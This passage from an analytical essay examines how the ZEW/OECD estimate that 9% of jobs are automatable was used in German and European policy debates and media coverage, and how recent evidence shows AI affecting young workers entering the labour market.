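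The ZEW work therefore seems to have been one supporting argument for a policy that already had powerful backers. It gave the ministry a respectable reason to reject the most alarming forecasts and helped draw attention to low-skilled workers. It is hard to identify a measure that Germany would have dropped if the estimate had been 20%.

### One report, two messages

Campaigners for training could also use the larger number from the same ZEW report. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, called for more public money for training, arguing that 42% of employees, over 14 million people, worked in occupations that were highly likely to be automated. It warned that whole occupations could disappear in the extreme case. The passage credits "BMAS 2015", and its sentence about new jobs being more demanding than the old ones closely follows the ZEW report by Bonin and colleagues. Bonin and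 colleagues had calculated the 42% mainly to show the effect of ignoring differences between workers, and they called their task-based approach more realistic. Some German labour researchers also listed the ZEW report among the studies with high estimates.

Others cited the report without relying on either percentage. Böckler Impuls (2015), a newsletter from a foundation close to the trade unions, cited it to argue that firms should prepare people in routine jobs for more demanding work. In a statement to a Bundestag committee, an expert drew on its economic reasoning that robots may be technically capable and still cost more than workers, and that firms need specialists to run them. The research service of the Bundestag (2018) listed the ZEW and bank studies together for members of parliament and described ZEW's approach as the differentiated one. These sources used different parts of the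 report for different purposes, which a citation count would not show.

The distinction between tasks and occupations also suited industry. In the consultation for the White Paper, the German machine builders' association, whose members sell automation equipment, stressed that machines could take over only tasks, not whole occupations. The point is largely right, but it is little help in predicting how many people a firm will keep once machines do half of their tasks.

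A low percentage can also encourage complacency by making governments feel they have time. The estimate that one job in eight is at high risk contains no date, and it leaves out the many workers just below the threshold. ZEW's own presentation added to this problem. Arnold and colleagues opened their 2016 policy brief by stating confidently that digital change alters work without replacing it and creates more jobs than it displaces. Their evidence for the second claim was the study by Gregory, Zierahn and Salomons, which covered 1999 to 2010 and so could not fully support a claim about the present.

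Elsewhere in the brief, Arnold and colleagues reported that 53% of German employees without a vocational qualification had automatable jobs, compared with 16% of those who had completed an apprenticeship and practically no university graduates. They warned that inequality could grow and that company training would not be enough, because the people at greatest risk were the least likely to see a need for it. They called for state programmes that begin before people lose their jobs. They also expected that some workers would not meet the new demands even with training, and admitted that they did not know what social policy should do for them. They thought that taxing capital less than wages might put labour at a disadvantage.

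Some experts doubted that any of the available figures were good enough to guide policy. One told a Bundestag committee that Germany lacked sufficiently detailed, up-to-date and representative data on digital and mobile work. Bonin and colleagues had made a similar complaint in 2015 and wanted surveys that recorded which technologies firms actually used and what then happened to jobs and wages.

### The European debate

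The European debate also began with a high estimate based on the Oxford scores. In 2014 Jeremy Bowles, writing for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, applied them to European occupations and put 54% of EU workers at high risk. The 9% estimate was a useful counterweight, but not the only one. In a 2016 article on Germany, Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, cited an IAB estimate that only 0.4% of employees had jobs that computers could replace entirely. It also reported a survey in which 10% of highly digitalised German firms planned to cut jobs in the short term, while almost 30% expected to create some.

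The IAB produced both the 0.4% and the 15% figures, which again shows how much such estimates depend on the threshold. Hardly any jobs consist entirely of tasks that a computer can do, but many more consist largely of them, and an employer might manage with fewer people even if only some tasks are automated.

The EU got its own estimate in 2018, when Konstantinos Pouliakas, an economist at its vocational training agency Cedefop, studied automation risk in the European labour market and arrived at 14%. His method was closer to Frey and Osborne's, but he used data on individual jobs. Arntz and colleagues welcomed the result as support for their view. European officials also no longer needed to use the 9% estimate. The Council of Europe's draft resolution of 2026 quotes the OECD's 27% instead.

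### Measuring AI at work in 2025 and 2026

German researchers now have some of the data that Bonin and colleagues asked for. *Digital Transformation and the Changing World of Work (DiWaBe 2.0)* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of the technologies that employees use, which found that more than half of German employees already used AI at work. Unlike the 9% estimate, this figure measures actual use of the technology, but it does not by itself show whether AI users are becoming more valuable or easier to replace.

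Surveys of employers address that question more directly. In May 2026 the Ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, asked nearly 3,000 German firms about AI. According to *AI Reshapes German Labor* (2026), a news report on the results, 19.2% of the firms already using AI thought it would be easy or very easy to replace recent university graduates with less skilled employees who worked with AI. These are opinions about what a firm could do, and most firms did not share them.

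The answer still doesn't fit well with the advice given in 2016. ZEW had estimated that almost no graduates held automatable jobs, so the obvious policy was to help everyone else gain qualifications. If AI lets less educated employees do graduates' work, some of the people Arntz and colleagues worried about most could benefit, and a degree would offer less protection than their model implied.

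## Media coverage and the authors' public statements

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn also argued publicly that machines take over tasks and that most jobs survive with different content. In *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected*, ZEW's press release for the 2016 paper, Zierahn said that machines "do not tend to replace professions as such but rather certain tasks". He added that firms could avoid job cuts as long as training enabled employees to do more of the work that complements machines.

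ZEW also made the estimate sound more like a forecast than it was. The release opens by saying that 9% of current jobs in OECD countries will be technically automatable "in the next two decades", but the model behind the figure has no time horizon. The release also omits the 70% threshold.

### How a job can survive automation

The three economists explained their reasoning at greater length in *A robot is coming for your job?*, an article for the World Economic Forum's website. They admitted that even 9% looked worrying, since it meant that machines might take over the jobs of almost one worker in ten. They repeated their paper's reasons for not expecting losses on that scale: firms adopt machines slowly, workers switch tasks, and technology creates new jobs. They doubted that the results applied to emerging economies, which often use older technology.

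The economists' message depends mostly on the claim that workers switch tasks. A new machine takes over some of the tasks in a job and makes workers more productive at others. A bookkeeper whose software enters the invoices can spend more time advising clients, and can advise them better because the accounts are always up to date. In the World Economic Forum article, the economists wrote that workers had already been moving from routine tasks towards creative and cognitive ones. They expected more varied and enjoyable work to replace monotonous work.

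Whether the bookkeeper stays employed also depends on demand, because switching tasks protects jobs only where customers buy more of the work people still do. Suppose a firm has four bookkeepers who each spend half the week on invoices and half on advice. Once software handles the invoices, the firm has work for all four only if clients want twice as much advice as before. If clients want the same amount, two bookkeepers are enough.

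Arntz and her co-authors took some evidence on customer demand from a study by Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn. That study is usually quoted for its net gain of 11.6 million European jobs between 1999 and 2010, which is the top of a range. Arnold and colleagues broke the figure down in a 2016 ZEW policy brief. Machines replaced labour equal to 9.6 million jobs, and extra demand for tradable goods added 8.7 million. Extra demand for local services added another 12.4 million if the owners of capital spent their profits in Europe, but only 2.8 million if they spent them elsewhere. The lower figure reduces the net gain to 1.9 million, so most of the 11.6 million depends on the assumption that owners spend their profits in Europe.

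Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn also wrote an English essay with their ZEW colleagues Daniel Arnold and Susanne Steffes, *No need for automation angst but automation policies* (Arnold et al., 2018), based largely on the policy brief. It appeared under the line "The naysayers are wrong", but the text is less optimistic. It reports that about two thirds of German employees said new technology had intensified their work, with more tasks to do at the same time. About 15% said digitalisation had lowered the skill requirements of their jobs over the previous five years, as did about one in three low-skilled workers.

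These answers cast doubt on the promise of more varied and enjoyable work. Automation can simplify a job without eliminating it, and the simpler job may pay less or be easier to automate later. Low-skilled workers were also somewhat less inclined to prepare for change. According to the German brief, 66% of employees without a vocational qualification saw a need to keep training, compared with 78% of all employees.

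### The two percentages in the media

The 47% estimate stayed in the news after the 9% estimate was published. On 3 September 2016, more than three months after the OECD paper appeared, the German news weekly Der Spiegel reported that 47% of US workers were in occupations that machines would probably take over in the next 10 to 20 years. This went further than Frey and Osborne, who had estimated only what was technically possible.

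Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used the Spiegel story in a talk for the Luxembourg labour ministry in May 2018. Their slides, *Digitization and the Future of Work* (2018), placed it next to a Spiegel issue of 17 April 1979 that described two camps of experts. One camp expected technology to destroy 80% of all jobs within 20 years, and the other thought it would take somewhat longer. The comparison is a good reason not to trust dates in such forecasts, but it doesn't show what machines can do now.

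The slides also present the estimate in the usual way, with 47% and 9% on the same chart. The contrast is memorable but overstates the effect of looking at individual workers' tasks, because the authors attributed the first nine points of the gap to data and method, as they explained on a later slide. Arnold and colleagues made the fairer comparison, between 38% and 9%, in their 2018 essay.

Some caveats disappeared before any journalist reported the figure. The World Economic Forum ran the economists' article with a picture caption saying that only 9% of all jobs across OECD countries are automatable. The economists had written nearly the same sentence themselves, several paragraphs before the qualifications. They also called the work a study "for the OECD", while ZEW's press release called it a ZEW study, so reporters could reasonably credit either organization.

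Other writers treated the two percentages as the ends of a range. Graus, Özgül and Steens (2021) wrote in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a research briefing on AI in companies, that earlier estimates of automation risk tended to vary between 9% and 47%. Both figures go back to the same 2013 workshop, so presenting them as a range makes the gap look like ordinary uncertainty about technology and leaves out the possibility that the workshop's experts were wrong.

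Arntz thought the press favoured stories of job loss. She and two other economists, Sebastian Blesse and Philipp Doerrenberg, listed examples published between 2015 and 2020 by the New York Times, the BBC, the Economist, the Guardian, Der Spiegel and Die Zeit. They also cited research by Kregel and colleagues, which found mostly negative coverage of robotic process automation, a type of software for routine office work. The examples are a selection and the research covers one technology, so neither shows how often newspapers reported the 9% estimate.

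### Whether reassuring evidence changes minds

The list of articles comes from *The End of Work Is Near, Isn't It?* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022), a study of whether research findings could calm people's fears. For the study, the polling company YouGov surveyed 3,066 people in the United States and 2,081 in Germany in February and March 2019. All were aged 18 to 55 and either had a job or were looking for one.

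More than half of the respondents expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and only about 10% expected unemployment to fall. Around 90% expected unequal effects, with low-skilled workers suffering most. Fewer respondents, between 25% and 30%, worried about losing their own job.

In *The End of Work Feels Near*, an updated version of the paper, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) pointed out that this share exceeded the published estimates of automation risk, including the 9%. The comparison is awkward because the survey question concerned unemployment within five years, and Arntz had long insisted that automation risk and job loss differ.

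For the experiment, Arntz and colleagues divided the respondents at random:

- **Employment message.** One group read that digital technology does not necessarily reduce employment, because it can make firms more competitive. As evidence, the researchers cited a study of industrial robots in 17 countries by the economists Graetz and Michaels, who had found no loss of working hours overall.
- **Inequality message.** Another group read that more qualified workers had displaced less qualified ones, with the same study as evidence.
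- **No message.** A control group answered the same questions without reading either text.

A fourth group answered the policy questions before the automation questions, but the order made no notable difference. Because no participant read the 9% estimate, the experiment tests how people respond to the authors' broader message that technology need not cause mass unemployment, and provides little evidence about how they respond to the number itself.

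The employment message reduced concern about rising unemployment by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. This is a small effect, enough to move a typical respondent from the middle of the range to about the 44th percentile of concern if the answers followed a bell curve. Still, it is not far below the gap of 0.2 standard deviations between left-wing and right-wing Americans on the same question. When the researchers questioned 2,225 of the American respondents again four weeks later, the effect had not faded. The inequality message had little effect, probably because most people already believed it.

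The employment message had less predictable effects on demand for policy. People who were already optimistic about technology responded by wanting less government intervention, while those with neutral views wanted slightly more. Pessimists' fear of mass unemployment fell the most, but they wanted the same policies as before. Arntz and colleagues concluded that information campaigns were unlikely to shift policy preferences in one clear direction.

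The economist Philipp Lergetporer and his co-authors ran a similar experiment with a less comforting message, telling people how automatable their own occupation was. On average, respondents had underestimated this, especially those in the most automatable occupations. The information made respondents more worried about their careers and raised willingness to train by five percentage points among people in highly automatable occupations.

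The term "underestimated" treats the occupation's score as right for each person in it. Arntz and her co-authors had disputed this, so some respondents may have judged their own jobs correctly. But the increase in willingness to train points to a conflict between the authors' public aims of calming people and persuading low-skilled workers to retrain, since some worry seems to help with retraining. In their own survey, people who expected automation to raise unemployment were more willing to invest in training.

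### The authors on generative AI

In 2019, before ChatGPT's release, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn wrote in a chapter on digitalisation that machine-learning systems could take over cognitive tasks that only humans had been able to do, including some that usually require highly skilled workers. Older software could do a task only if programmers could spell out its rules, whereas these systems learn patterns from examples and so can also do tasks that people cannot fully explain how to do. Arntz and her colleagues still concluded that low-skilled workers were the most exposed, relying on their 2016 results, which depended on expert judgements made in 2013.

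Arntz's later work is more cautious. In the 2022 version of the survey paper, Arntz and colleagues asked whether "automation angst" reflected "correctable misperceptions". Two years later, Arntz and colleagues wrote of perceptions and concerns instead, because "angst" might be too strong a word. They added that the effects of the latest AI, such as ChatGPT, remained largely unknown. They still held that most research had found automation to have no effect or a slightly positive effect on total employment, but they acknowledged that this research describes past technology.

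Arntz gave journalists a statement on AI and the labour market in May 2023, when she was a professor of labour economics at the University of Heidelberg, according to her profile (*Prof. Dr. Melanie Arntz*) at Science Media Center Germany, which supplies the press with expert comment. The 2024 paper lists her at ZEW and Heidelberg. She also co-wrote the 2025 survey of the technologies that German employees use.

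### Changing tasks and disappearing jobs

The strongest support for the view that tasks change more than jobs disappear comes from past computerisation, where Spitz-Oener found that most of the adjustment took place within occupations. This doesn't show that the same people adapted, since the figures would look similar if firms had replaced typists with better-trained assistants.

In their Luxembourg talk, Arntz and colleagues presented estimates of how more recent technology had affected employment in Germany. Between 2011 and 2016, machines replaced labour equal to 5.0% of employment. Higher productivity added 6.9% and changes in labour supply subtracted 0.9%, which left a net gain of 1.0%. The changes were larger within occupational groups, with employment growing by 9% in analytical occupations and 6% in interactive ones, and falling by 5% in routine cognitive ones.

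AI now does much of the analytical work that was growing at the time. In May 2026, the German newspaper F.A.Z. described language models that structure complex arguments, summarise demanding texts and write computer programs on their own. In the 2016 model, time spent programming or reading professional publications lowered a worker's automation risk. The economists' advice to move towards creative and cognitive tasks is harder to follow now that machines are taking on such tasks too, leaving workers fewer safe ones to switch to.

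Zika, Hassemer and colleagues expect AI to affect highly skilled jobs more than earlier software did (*Künstliche Intelligenz*, a 2025 projection by the German employment institute IAB). A research summary from the German science news service idw lists data analysts, software developers and translators among the most exposed, and construction workers and nurses among the least. Exposure can mean that AI helps people with their work or that it replaces them. Clerical work, assistance roles and call centres may partly disappear, which would hurt bookkeeping clerks, for whom the 2016 paper had been partly reassuring.

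Slow adoption still gives workers some protection. According to the F.A.Z. article, the use of AI lags behind its capabilities in many places, even though ChatGPT's weekly users nearly doubled in a year. Arnold and colleagues had based their argument on a 2016 survey in which about half of German firms used the newest digital technologies, but these made up only 5% of their production equipment and 8% of their office equipment. The firms complained of high investment costs. Such obstacles are smaller now, since an employee can start using a chatbot without a new production line.

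German employment figures from late 2026 fit the authors' view for most workers, but not for the youngest. In *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?*, an article on the IAB's website, Ketheeswaran (2026) reported that AI had caused no general fall in employment. Among younger workers the effect was negative and growing, though still small compared with the effects of the business cycle.

The IAB's press release, *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), gave both findings in its title: AI is no job killer so far, but increasingly affects people starting their careers. ntv's report, *Studie liefert Hinweise auf erschwerten Berufseinstieg durch KI* (2026), led with the finding on young people. This time the news coverage kept the main qualification, as ntv's summary also said that the data did not confirm fears of job loss for most age groups.

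A month later, ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) reported similar evidence from a new early indicator. Employment was falling among young entrants in occupations highly exposed to AI, while overall employment remained stable. Clemens Fuest, the institute's president, saw no broad job losses so far but said that people starting their careers noticed the change first. The OECD had looked for sudden breaks in data from several countries and found that language models played only a limited role in young people's difficulties.

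The argument about switching tasks applies to people who already have a job. An experienced accountant can leave the first draft of a report to AI and spend the time with clients, but the graduate who would have written that draft may never get hired. In that case, the accountant's job changes as Arntz and her co-authors expected, but the occupation still loses a post. The labour-market researcher Oliver Schlenker described a similar split in an interview with Lohner (2026), published in *Wie stark KI Berufseinsteiger unter Druck setzt*. He said that generative AI can compete with young workers in particular, while older employees benefit.

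In *Resilienz statt Reskilling* ("Resilience instead of reskilling"), Teutloff and Braesemann (2025) argue that generative AI also changes the balance of power between workers and employers. If AI lets many more people do a translator's remaining tasks, she may keep her job but have to accept lower pay.
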